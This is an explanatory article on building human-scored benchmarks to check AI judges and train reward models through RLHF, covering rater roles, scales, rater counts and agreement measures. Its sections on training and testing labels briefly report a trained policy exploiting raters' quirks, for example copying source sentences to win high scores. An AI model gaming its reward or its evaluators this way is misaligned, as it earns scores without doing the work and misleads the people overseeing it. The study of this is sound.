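# Human-scored benchmarks for AI judges and their use in training reward models

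## AI judges, human scores and reward models

An AI judge is a language model that grades, labels or compares other models' answers. Developers use one when there is no answer key and having people read every answer would be too slow or expensive, as with summaries, advice or explanations. Because a judge can be wrong, developers check it before relying on it by having people score a sample of the same answers and comparing the two sets of scores. The sample and its human scores make up a human-scored benchmark. Developers also use human scores like these to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method behind many chat assistants.

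### What a judge does, and why matching text fails

A judge's input usually holds the original prompt, the answer, and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria or a description of each grade. Its output is a grade, often with a reason attached. Here is an invented example:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | In one sentence, why does the moon have phases? |
| Answer | The moon has phases because the Earth's shadow covers different parts of it as it moves around the Earth. |
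| Rubric | 5: right cause, clearly put. 3: right cause, but vague or hard to follow. 1: wrong cause. Use 2 and 4 for cases in between. |
| Judge's grade | 1. The Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not phases. |

An older kind of program would grade the answer by comparing its words with a reference answer's. Suppose the reference is "The moon has phases because we see different parts of its sunlit half as it moves around the Earth." The wrong answer in the table shares 14 of its 19 words with that sentence. A correct answer could be worded differently, such as "The sun always lights half the moon, and over a month we face more and then less of that half." It shares 6 of its 20 words with the reference, so word matching ranks the wrong answer higher.

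BLEU, for years the most widely used metric in machine translation, refines this count. It measures how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a machine's translation also occur in a human reference translation, and penalizes translations that are too short. *What is a Better Translation?* (Koehn, 2011) looks back on six years of running evaluation campaigns for translation systems and lists BLEU's faults. Ten human translators of one short Chinese sentence produced ten different English versions, so a good translation may match a given reference poorly. BLEU gives "not" the same weight as any other word, although leaving it out reverses the meaning. Human translations, when scored against other human translations, received barely higher scores than machine output, if higher at all.

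The problem is worse with chat assistants. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that most of the questions they put to assistants had no reference answer. An AI judge can work from the rubric alone. Where a reference solution exists, as in mathematics, the developer can add it to the judge's prompt.

### Three forms of human score

Raters, the people who score the answers, do so in one of three ways.

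A pointwise score is a grade for one answer on its own. Koehn's raters graded how much of the original meaning a translation kept, from 5 ("all meaning") down to 1 ("none"), and graded its fluency separately. Such a score shows whether an answer is good enough, which a comparison with another answer cannot. But people use scales differently. Some of Koehn's raters hardly ever gave a 1, while one gave mostly 2s.

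A pairwise preference is a choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with a tie as a third option, so raters don't have to interpret the points on a scale. In the 2007 translation campaign, raters agreed on 58% of comparisons, against 33% expected by chance, and on 38 to 40% of five-point ratings, against 20% by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) also found that comparisons were easier than scores for people to give in some domains, and just as useful for learning what they want. Some projects have raters compare more than two answers at a time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had them pick the best of four texts, which spread the effort of reading each prompt over more answers. However, a preference does not show whether the chosen answer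 is good or bad.

The third form is pass or fail on a single rubric item, such as "names the changing view of the sunlit half as the cause". A typical item for summaries, given in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), is whether the article supports a particular sentence. Narrow questions tend to produce more consistent answers. When Koehn's raters marked edited translations as correct or incorrect, they agreed 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The raters still varied a good deal in strictness, and some passed only 60% of translations by professionals.

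A developer can turn pointwise scores into preferences. For example, five graded answers to one prompt yield ten pairs, minus any ties. But a developer can't determine an answer's rubric score from preferences alone, however many there are.

### What a benchmark record contains

Each record holds the prompt, the answer (or two answers, for a preference), every rater's score, and a reference label, which is the single value the developer will compare with the judge's output. The label is often a mean or a majority vote. If three raters give the moon answer 1, 1 and 3, the majority vote is 1 and the mean is 1.67, so the judge's grade of 1 matches the majority vote but is 0.67 below the mean. Whoever builds the benchmark has to choose how to compute the label and state that choice.

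Individual scores should be kept even when only the label is used in the calculation. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used summaries that five people had each graded −1, 0 or 1, and treated the average as the truth. The individual scores are needed to tell whether an average of 0 means that all five people gave the summary a 0 or that they disagreed, for example with two scores of 1, two of −1 and one of 0.

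Christiano and colleagues stored each comparison as the two items and a weight for each. They put all the weight on the item the rater preferred, or split it evenly if the rater found the two equally good. They left out any pair the rater could not compare.

### How a reward model differs from a judge

Like an AI judge, a reward model scores answers. It is trained to predict how people would rate them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built their reward model from a language model that could already write summaries, adding a final layer that outputs one number. The input contains the post and the summary but no rubric, so the model's standard comes from the human scores in its training data. A developer can change an AI judge's criteria by editing its prompt, but generally has to collect new scores and train again to change a reward model's.

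The outputs of AI judges and reward models also mean different things. A judge's 4 out of 5 refers to a description in the rubric, while a reward of 1.3 from a model fitted to preferences has meaning only when compared with another reward. The gap between the two corresponds to the probability that a person would pick one answer over the other, much as a gap in Elo points predicts the winner of a chess game. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries had an average reward of 0.

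The same model can serve as both a judge and a reward model. A judge's verdicts can be used as training data, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) contains a prompt for this purpose. The judge receives a conversation and two possible responses, picks the one that better fits a single principle "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives", and returns only the letter A or B. That letter can stand in for a rater's preference. Conversely, anyone can score two answers with a reward model and treat the higher score as a verdict, and Gu and colleagues count reward models among the roles of an AI judge for this or a similar reason. In *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) describe a method in which a single model answers prompts, grades the answers and then compares its own gradings, and the comparisons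 become training data for the judge.

### RLHF in four steps

In reinforcement learning, the policy, here the language model being trained, produces an answer, the answer is given a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training produces far too many answers for people to score them all, so a reward model scores them instead. Ziegler and colleagues used two million answers in each training run but had human labels for at most 60,000 samples.

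1. **Collect human scores.** Developers sample several answers to each prompt, and raters compare them. Stiennon and colleagues gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, a general assistant, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired a team of 40 contractors and used rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts.

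2. **Fit a reward model.** Training adjusts it until the answers that people preferred tend to get the higher numbers.

3. **Train the policy against the reward model.** This step needs prompts but no human labels. The policy usually starts as a model that has already learned to imitate human-written answers, and most projects penalize it for drifting far from that start. Stiennon and colleagues used the total reward

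   R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

   where r(x, y) is the reward model's number for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large for answers that the starting model would almost never have produced. Those are also the answers least like anything the raters scored, where the reward model's numbers are least reliable.

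4. **Evaluate the result.** A rising reward proves little, since the training exists to raise it. People therefore score the new policy's answers to fresh prompts. Raters preferred the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues' smaller model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate, the figure was 43%.

Developers can then repeat the process with answers from the new policy. Whether this helps depends on the task. When Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels during training, raters preferred the resulting summaries 71% of the time over those from a policy trained with labels only on the original model's output. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a cheerful tone, collecting labels during training made no difference.

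### Labels for training and labels for testing

Training a reward model takes many labels, because the model has to learn a standard that holds across all kinds of prompts and answers, but those labels can be fairly noisy. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their model that raters answer at random 10% of the time. In the cheerful-tone task, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired raters on only 38% of four-way choices, where chance would give 25%. Training with 5,000 such choices still produced a policy whose texts raters preferred to the original model's more than 85% of the time.

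When raters share an error, more labels only teach it to the reward model more firmly. In the summarization task, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick sign of accuracy, and those raters scored the copied summaries very well.

Testing a judge can take far fewer labels than training a model, because the labels are only used to measure the judge. Zheng and colleagues released about 3,000 expert votes on answers to 80 questions, a twentieth of the number of comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for training. With so few labels, each one has to be good, because a careless label causes a correct judgment to be counted as a mistake. This is why it helps to have several raters score each answer, give them written instructions and check their work.

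The test labels must also be independent of the training data. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it, because the policy has an incentive to exploit their quirks, and the same raters will then reward this with high scores. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both training and test data, and brought in raters who had produced no training labels. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. This suggests that InstructGPT was not just exploiting the original raters' quirks. However, both groups were contractors working for the same company, and Ouyang and colleagues say that their training fits the model to a specific group of people, mostly their raters and researchers.

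Which answers are labelled also matters. Böhm and colleagues argue that an evaluation metric should rank answers correctly at every level of quality, whereas a reward should above all separate the best answers from mediocre and bad ones. A set of labels that suits one purpose may therefore be poorly suited to the other.

### Where the practice comes from

Researchers in this area first used human scores to test metrics. From 2005, an annual workshop on machine translation collected the output of competing systems and had people score it, and researchers checked whether BLEU and other metrics agreed with those scores. They often did, but Koehn reports that the metrics underrated machine output that a person had corrected and systems built on hand-written rules. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues compared twelve metrics with human scores for 2,500 summaries. The correlations were between about 0.26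 and 0.34, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, and more than half of the summaries that a metric rated as good were not good according to the raters. ROUGE, the standard word-matching metric for summaries, could rank whole systems when researchers averaged its scores over many documents, but reinforcement learning rewards one summary at a time. So Böhm and colleagues fitted a reward model to the same human scores and trained summarizers against it, and people rated the results above those of systems trained on ROUGE.

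Language model training adopted preference labels from work on robotics and games. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Fifteen minutes to five hours of human time was enough to teach most of the tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without a hand-written reward. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and by 2022 Ouyang and colleagues had used it to train a general assistant. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues proposed that models trained this way had learned enough about people's preferences to replace human raters. They had GPT-4 grade other assistants and compared its verdicts with two sets of human votes, one from experts and one from visitors to a public website. The verdicts matched the human votes more than 80% of the time,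 about as often as people agreed with one another.

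## Collecting the human scores

The developer of a human-scored benchmark has to decide whose judgement the scores represent, which answers to include, what to ask the raters, how to train and check them, and how many should score each answer. The later choices depend on the first. A rater who keeps disagreeing with the developer may be a problem or a useful finding, depending on what the scores are for.

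### Whose judgement the scores stand for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters stand in for developers who don't have time to grade everything themselves. A rater should answer as the developers would, and the developers can overrule anyone who doesn't. In the second, evidence, raters know something the developers don't, either a fact, such as whether a contract clause is enforceable, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. In the third, authority, the raters' decision counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a representative group whose verdict the developers have agreed to act on even when they would have decided otherwise.

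Each role calls for different raters, questions and checks. Coyne splits evidence in two, because facts and opinions need different treatment:

| Role | Whom to recruit | Example of a question | How to check the scores | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Against the developers' own labels, and raters against one another | One label per answer is usually enough |
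| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant expertise | "Given what you know, do you think this is true?" | Raters against one another | One label per answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | "Do you think most people would find this offensive?" | Neither check fits, because people really do differ | Keep the share of raters who gave each score |
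| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this?" | Neither check fits | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne classes OpenAI's InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with those researchers. Coyne classes a 2022 Anthropic project as evidence, because raters mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and the company did not filter them by agreement. Both projects collected labels for training, but the same choice arises with a test set, where it determines whether a judge that disagrees with the raters is wrong.

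A project runs into trouble when it gives raters roles that conflict. If a developer wants to know what the public finds offensive but drops raters who disagree with the developer's own labels, the scores end up reflecting the developer's view. Vague instructions cause the same problem less obviously. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, the rater's own view or community standards. Raters who interpret it differently will disagree even when they see the answer in the same way. Coyne suspects this partly explains why agreement among raters is so often low.

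The authority role is the hardest to defend in practice. The developer hires the raters and writes the questions, so how much authority the raters have is open to question. Coyne replies that organizations can delegate power to people they appoint, as governments do with independent agencies. This defense works only if the developer doesn't interfere with the result and the sample of raters is representative. Few benchmarks scored by a few dozen contractors could meet either condition, and a developer who presents such scores as the public's decision is avoiding responsibility for its own choices.

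Coyne's main advice is to divide the scoring into separate questions and treat each one according to its role. For an explanation of the moon's phases, people who know some astronomy should score whether the cause is right. Primary school teachers, or ten-year-olds themselves, should score whether a ten-year-old would follow the explanation. The developer decides whether the tone suits the product, and raters can learn to score this from the developer's examples.

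### Which answers to include

A benchmark needs answers of varied quality, including enough bad ones to test whether the judge catches them. If the raters pass 90 of 100 answers, a judge that passes everything will agree with them 90% of the time.

A benchmark should include extra answers near the pass mark. Suppose a developer plans to release any answer that the judge grades 3 or higher. The judge could grade every 1 and 5 correctly but put half of the 2s and 3s on the wrong side of the pass mark, and a benchmark with few 2s and 3s would barely reveal the problem. Oversampling borderline answers makes overall agreement look worse than it would in ordinary use. The builder can correct for this by recording how common each kind of answer is in real traffic and weighting the results to match.

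The answers should also come from several models. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists unnaturally high scores for text from the same model among the known faults of AI judges. A benchmark with a single source model can't separate this from ordinary leniency. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA benchmark for judges that compare answers with a reference answer, used four source models and six sets of questions, from reading comprehension to corporate filings. The models answered with no documents, with documents found by a search, and with the documents known to contain the answer. This is a good way to get a natural spread of quality, since a model without the documents will often make the mistakes that models usually make.

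Even so, three of the four source models belong to the Llama family. The fourth, Mixtral-8x22B, was also one of the 54 judges that Han and colleagues tested, and it agreed most with the raters. Having written some of the answers may not have affected its agreement, but a breakdown of the results by source model would show whether it did.

### Rubric scores or preferences

How the question is asked can change the outcome more than any other choice. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys evaluate legal work on the same 30 tasks using both rubric scores and pairwise preferences. The tasks came from a private collection assembled by Harvey, a legal AI company, and included revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour and drafting questions for a first client interview. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for what a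 good answer should contain and deductions for faults such as invented material.

To compare two ways of measuring quality, the researchers needed a standard that depended on neither. To make one, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 versions of the work for each task at each of three levels: "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompt set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance, all to the same level. The researchers deliberately kept the differences between levels small. When GPT-5.4 chose between an excellent and a good version, it picked the excellent one in 69 of 100 pairs. Other ways of producing the levels raised such figures to as much as 90%, but the researchers feared these methods would make the comparisons too easy.

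The scores came from 51 attorneys with a median of ten years' experience, 11 of them from two large American law firms and 40 recruited through the data company Snorkel AI. Each attorney alternated between rubric tasks, where they scored all three versions, and preference tasks, where they compared the three possible pairs. They could skip tasks outside their expertise, but not because they disliked the method. In 242 hours, they produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

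| Measure | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation compares the intended order with the order obtained by pooling all the attorneys' judgements on a task. With three levels and no ties, it is 1 if the two orders match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. An average of 0.908 over 30 tasks means the preferences nearly always put the levels in the right order, while an average of 0.150 is not much better than ordering them at random.

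A single preference was far less reliable, matching the intended order only two times in three. Pooling explains the difference. Each pair of levels on each task had about 17 preferences, and if 17 people independently choose correctly 67% of the time, their majority will be right more than nine times in ten. Pooling rubric scores doesn't help in the same way if the rubric rewards the wrong things, because averaging more scores only measures those things more precisely. Yang and colleagues found that, on individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons between versions of different quality were ties. The criteria mostly recorded whether some element was present, and a merely adequate answer often had it too.

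The benchmark has a serious limitation, however, because one model produced the quality levels by following one kind of prompt, which raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real legal work is more uneven, and a brief may be thorough but unclear. The prompt also made better answers longer. A program that only counted words and chose the longer version would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than any method in the study.

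Yang and colleagues tested how much this mattered. They kept the excellent versions and had the model write new good or intermediate versions that were longer, and then 12 of the original attorneys judged 300 of these altered pairs. The excellent version had won 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, and now it won 43.7%. To divide the original advantage, they assumed that length had helped the excellent version before the change exactly as much as it hurt it afterwards:

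p(before) = 0.5 + Q + L

p(after) = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the part of the advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about 66% of the advantage over chance is associated with length. This estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%. L may not all be bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more of what matters. Without L, though, the preferences would have matched the intended order on about 57% of these pairs, not far above the rubrics' 54.2% on the full set. Yang and colleagues did not run the same length test on the rubrics, so the size of the preferences' advantage over rubrics at equal length is unknown.

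The saving in time is better established, although attorneys who simply favoured the longer document would also have been quick. Preferences seem the better choice for a builder who mainly needs to rank systems, provided that the benchmark includes pairs in which the shorter answer is better. A builder who needs to know why an answer failed still needs a rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two by giving raters the rubric as a guide but asking them only for a preference.

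### The numbers on the scale

If the raters give grades, the range of the scale matters too. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six AI judges score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six existing benchmarks, covering sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and open-ended chat. The researchers compared the average human score for each item with the judges' average using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when one set is systematically higher.

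Agreement between people and models was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The students were highly consistent with one another on all three scales, and their average scores had a reliability of at least 0.94, so the choice of scale mainly affected agreement between people and models.

This is modest support for a 0–5 scale. The gap between 0.853 and 0.840 is small for a study with 150 items and a dozen raters of similar background. The best scale also varied by task. The 0–100 scale did best on sentence similarity and the 0–10 scale on open-ended chat questions, though 25 items per task are too few to establish a rule for either. Because the study allowed fractions on every scale, it compares numeric ranges and doesn't show whether five or six grades, each with a written description, would do better than ten.

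The raters and the judge should use the same scale from the start, because a judge's 8 out of 10 is not reliably equivalent to 4 out of 5. When Li and colleagues had the same judge score the same answers on different scales, the scores agreed closely for sentence similarity and toxicity but much less well for chat answers and summaries.

### Training and checking raters

NVIDIA prepared its raters carefully for *Judge's Verdict*. Han and colleagues chose them from a pool of professionals in North America with a university degree, relevant expertise, native-level English and experience of scoring answers based on retrieved documents. Training began with examples of correct scoring, followed by a pilot of 350 tasks in which reviewers checked every score. Raters had to reach 80% accuracy before starting the real work. Three raters then scored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, while reviewers continued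 to check quality and held weekly sessions. This produced 5,982 scores for 1,994 answers. Agreement among the raters was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A long pilot makes an accuracy bar more reliable. After 350 checked tasks, a rater's measured accuracy will usually be within about 4 percentage points of their true accuracy, but after 50 tasks the margin is about 11 points. With a 50-task pilot, many weak raters would pass an 80% bar and some good ones would fail it.

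An accuracy bar also makes sense only if someone already has the right answers. This is reasonable in NVIDIA's case, because the raters were comparing answers with a reference. On a question of taste or public opinion, the same bar would remove people for holding a different view, which is the mistake Coyne warns about. Raters who have learned from the same examples and passed the same test will agree more than newly recruited ones, so NVIDIA's agreement figure of 0.79 does not show how much professionals in general would agree.

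Whether to answer raters' later questions also depends on whether the builder wants them to apply its standard or judge independently. OpenAI answered its InstructGPT raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, which makes sense if they were supposed to apply OpenAI's standard. Anthropic kept a similar channel even though it wanted its raters' independent judgement. Coyne criticizes the project for this, but allows that it may not have been possible to run the project otherwise. A builder who wants independent scores can still explain the instructions, but should avoid telling raters how to score particular answers.

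### Suggestions and surface impressions

To save time, a builder might show raters the AI judge's grade for each answer and ask them to correct it. This invites anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Suppose raters working alone would agree with the judge on 70 of 100 answers. If they see its grades first and accept 10 of the 30 they would otherwise have disputed, measured agreement rises to 80 of 100, even though the judge is no better.

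For a test set, raters should therefore commit to a score before seeing any suggestions from a model. If the budget requires suggestions, as it might for a large training set, the builder can have a random portion scored without them and compare the two groups. Earlier answers can also anchor raters, since an ordinary answer looks worse after a brilliant one. Li and colleagues shuffled the items and varied the order of the three scales for this reason, and Yang and colleagues gave each attorney the tasks in random order.

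Raters also respond to how an answer reads. A confident tone, fluent prose and tidy formatting are easier to notice than a wrong date, and a rater in a hurry may take them as signs that the writer knows the subject. The attorneys' judgments shifted when the other answer became the longer one, which suggests that experience doesn't fully protect against superficial cues. High agreement doesn't rule out the problem either, because raters who all rely on the same cue will agree closely.

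Asking about accuracy separately, before the overall score, helps, as does giving raters the time and sources to check claims. A builder can also test directly whether style affects scores, as Yang and colleagues did with length. One way is to rewrite some correct answers in a hesitant style, polish some wrong ones, and mix both into the ordinary work. If scores follow the style, the instructions or the raters' training need to change before anyone uses the labels to test a judge.

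### How many raters per answer

Researchers who can collect 1,000 scores could get one score for each of 1,000 answers, or 20 for each of 50. They commonly collect three to five per answer and keep the most common score. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, used simulations to find which split makes it easiest to tell a better model from a worse one. The simulated models only produce labels, so they could just as well be two AI judges.

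For each item, the simulator first draws β, the probability that a rater will choose each label, from a distribution fitted to real ratings. It then produces K human labels and K labels from model A, all using β. Model B's labels follow slightly different probabilities:

γ = (1 − ε)β + εϱ

where ϱ is a random set of probabilities and ε, between 0.1 and 0.4, sets how far B departs from the raters. Model A is therefore better by design. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of N items and K labels per item, and checked whether A's lead was larger than chance would produce in 95% of cases if the two models were equally good. They fitted the simulator to five sets of ratings, including toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations and offensive language, and tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels with up to 500 raters per item.

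For every set of ratings, at least one performance measure needed no more than 1,000 labels in total, almost always with more than ten raters per item. The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on the measure. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, their summary of the work, Korn and Welty (2026) advise rating more items when the goal is to match the majority vote, and using more raters per item, often above ten, when the goal is to reproduce the range of people's opinions.

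To see why the two goals differ, suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic and 40% don't. Over many runs, one judge calls it toxic every time and another does so 55% of the time. Both match the majority. Total variation, one of the measures in the study, adds up the differences between the shares for each label. It is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for the first judge and 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 for the second, so the second is much closer to how people responded. But a builder with three raters can't reliably tell a 60–40 split from a 90–10 one. The judge also has to label each item repeatedly, as each model did K times in the simulations, because a single label has no spread to compare.

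Other studies suggest caution about both the 1,000-label figure and the simple rule for splitting the labels. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, point out that the earlier simulations treated every score as independent, although in practice each rater scores many items and is strict or lenient on all of them. They resampled real ratings while keeping each rater's habits intact. For toxic comments that the same people had scored in batches of 20, the budget needed to detect a difference in majority-vote accuracy rose from 500 labels to 2,500. These figures are for ε = 0.3, a fairly large gap between the two models, and telling apart two judges of similar quality would take more labels.

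The advice to favour items over raters for majority votes also failed on some of the data. One rater per comment was best for toxic comments, but the most efficient design for chatbot safety had 40 people score each of 125 conversations. This is probably because people were divided on most of those conversations, so a few votes were a poor guide to the majority view. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports similar results on seven datasets, where collecting as many as 100 scores per item could make the outcome more reproducible than spending the same budget on more items with fewer scores each.

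*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) seems to contradict this, but both results can be true. It reports that studies ranked the competing systems more stably when one person rated each document than when two people rated half as many documents. That comparison covers only the step from one rater to two. Adding a second rater does little to show how a population divides, and it halves the number of documents.

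Instead of borrowing a number from another task, a builder can run a pilot. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, uses a standard formula from psychological testing. If ρ₁ is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same drawing, the average of k raters has a reliability of

ρₖ = kρ₁ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ₁]

For a reliability of at least 0.75, the number of raters per item, k, must be at least 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁, where ρ₁ is the correlation between single raters. That means 2 raters when ρ₁ is 0.6, 5 when it is 0.4 and 12 when it is 0.2. In the pilot for *PainterBench*, raters scored 30 drawings. Because such a small pilot gives an uncertain estimate of ρ₁, the builders planned for the low end of its plausible range. This meant 12 raters for creativity and 8 for whether the subject was recognizable, and they then used 12 for both. The formula gives the number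 of raters needed for a stable mean, but describing the spread of opinion may take more.

### What a single label leaves out

A majority vote produces the same label from a 6–4 split as from a unanimous verdict, and an average can hide a split too. If a minority group judges a certain kind of answer differently, majority voting removes the group's view from the final label on every such answer. Coyne thinks this is acceptable when raters stand in for the developers or report on facts, since most disagreement is then error. It is a loss when the benchmark should represent a population.

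Keeping all the scores doesn't capture the uncertainty within a single rater, who may find that the instructions allow more than one score. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose letting raters mark every score they consider reasonable, whereas the usual form makes them choose one.

Suppose ten raters score an explanation that gives the right cause of the moon's phases in slightly loose wording. The rubric gives 5 to a clear answer and 3 to a vague one, and all ten raters think 3 and 4 are both fair. If they have to choose one score, seven might pick 3 out of habit and three might pick 4. A judge that answers 4 then disagrees with the majority label, although all ten raters would have accepted its score. Another judge could look better only because it settles close calls the way most raters do. If raters instead mark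 every score they find reasonable, 3 and 4 both count as acceptable, and a judge that answers 1 is clearly wrong.

Fractional scores, which Li and colleagues allowed, are a partial substitute for marking several scores, but a 3.5 could mean either that the answer lies between two grades or that the rater can't decide. Marking several scores takes longer, and a rater who marks nearly all of them provides no useful information, so the instructions should limit raters to scores they would be willing to defend. The method works best for borderline answers and loosely worded rubrics. If raters often mark three or more grades, the rubric probably needs rewriting.

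### What to publish

Other people can check or reuse a benchmark only if they have the individual scores, with an anonymous code that identifies each rater across items. Without those codes, nobody can tell whether disagreement comes from difficult answers or from one unusually strict rater, and the calculations of Pandita, Welty and colleagues are impossible. Han and colleagues published 600 of the 5,982 individual scores they collected, covering 200 answers, which is enough to try out their method but not to repeat the full analysis.

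The builder should publish the full instructions and training examples, since a small change in wording can change what raters think they are judging. The builder should also report how it chose raters, how many failed the pilot, and which answers raters could skip, and label each answer with the model and prompt that produced it.

Agreement is best reported separately for each kind of task. In the grading-scale study, the six AI judges' averages on the 0–5 scale had a reliability of 0.944 over all items, but only 0.573 on summaries. The toxicity and sentence-similarity items raised the overall figure, which would have badly misled someone planning to use such judges for summaries.

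The builder should explain how and at what stage disputes were settled. Raters may vote, average their scores, discuss the answer until they agree, or pass it to a senior reviewer. Han and colleagues write that their production work used "three-annotator consensus", and elsewhere they define the consensus score as the mean of the three scores. If raters discuss an answer before their scores are recorded, they will agree more than if they had worked alone, and a judge required to match that agreement faces a harder test. The safest practice is to record the independent scores first and store any agreed score in a separate column.

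## Measuring how far a judge agrees with people

Once the human scores are recorded, the builder runs the judge on the same answers and compares the two sets of scores. No single number fully describes how well they match. A judge can agree with people on most answers and still accept far too many bad ones, or it can rank answers exactly as people do but give every one the wrong grade.

### Pass or fail

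Suppose people accept 120 of 200 answers and reject 80. The judge accepts 108 of the 120 and 24 of the 80.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| People reject | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

They agree on 108 + 56 = 164 answers, so raw agreement is 164/200 = 0.82. Even a judge that passed every answer would reach 0.60.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. Imagine that the judge still accepts 66% of the answers but picks them at random. People and judge would then both accept 0.60 × 0.66 = 0.396 of the answers and both reject 0.40 × 0.34 = 0.136, so chance agreement is 0.532. With pₒ for observed agreement and pₑ for chance agreement,

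κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) ≈ 0.62

The denominator is the largest possible gain over chance, and this judge achieves 62% of it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. A judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

Kappa doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake, so the builder also needs sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of the answers people accept that the judge also accepts, here 108/120 = 0.9. Specificity is the share of the answers people reject that the judge also rejects, here 56/80 = 0.7. A developer who screens medical advice would worry much more about the 24 bad answers the judge accepted than about the 12 good ones it rejected. The judge also accepts 66% of all answers, while people accept 60%. A later section shows how to correct this error.

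Kappa also depends on the share of answers that people accept. If people accept 180 of the 200 answers and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the judge accepts 162 of those 180 and 6 of the 20 that people reject. Raw agreement rises to 0.88, but chance agreement rises to 0.772 and kappa falls to 0.47. On the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which many papers still use, the same judge drops from "substantial" to "moderate" agreement. Kappas from benchmarks with different shares of good answers are therefore not comparable. If the builder publishes the four counts in the table, readers can calculate every figure.

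### Graded scores

When raters give grades, a judge that gives a 4 instead of a 5 has made a smaller mistake than one that gives a 1. Many papers measure the match with Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where xᵢ is the human score for answer i, yᵢ is the judge's, and x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. It equals 1 whenever the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, with tied answers sharing their average rank, so it equals 1 whenever the two sets of scores put the answers in the same order.

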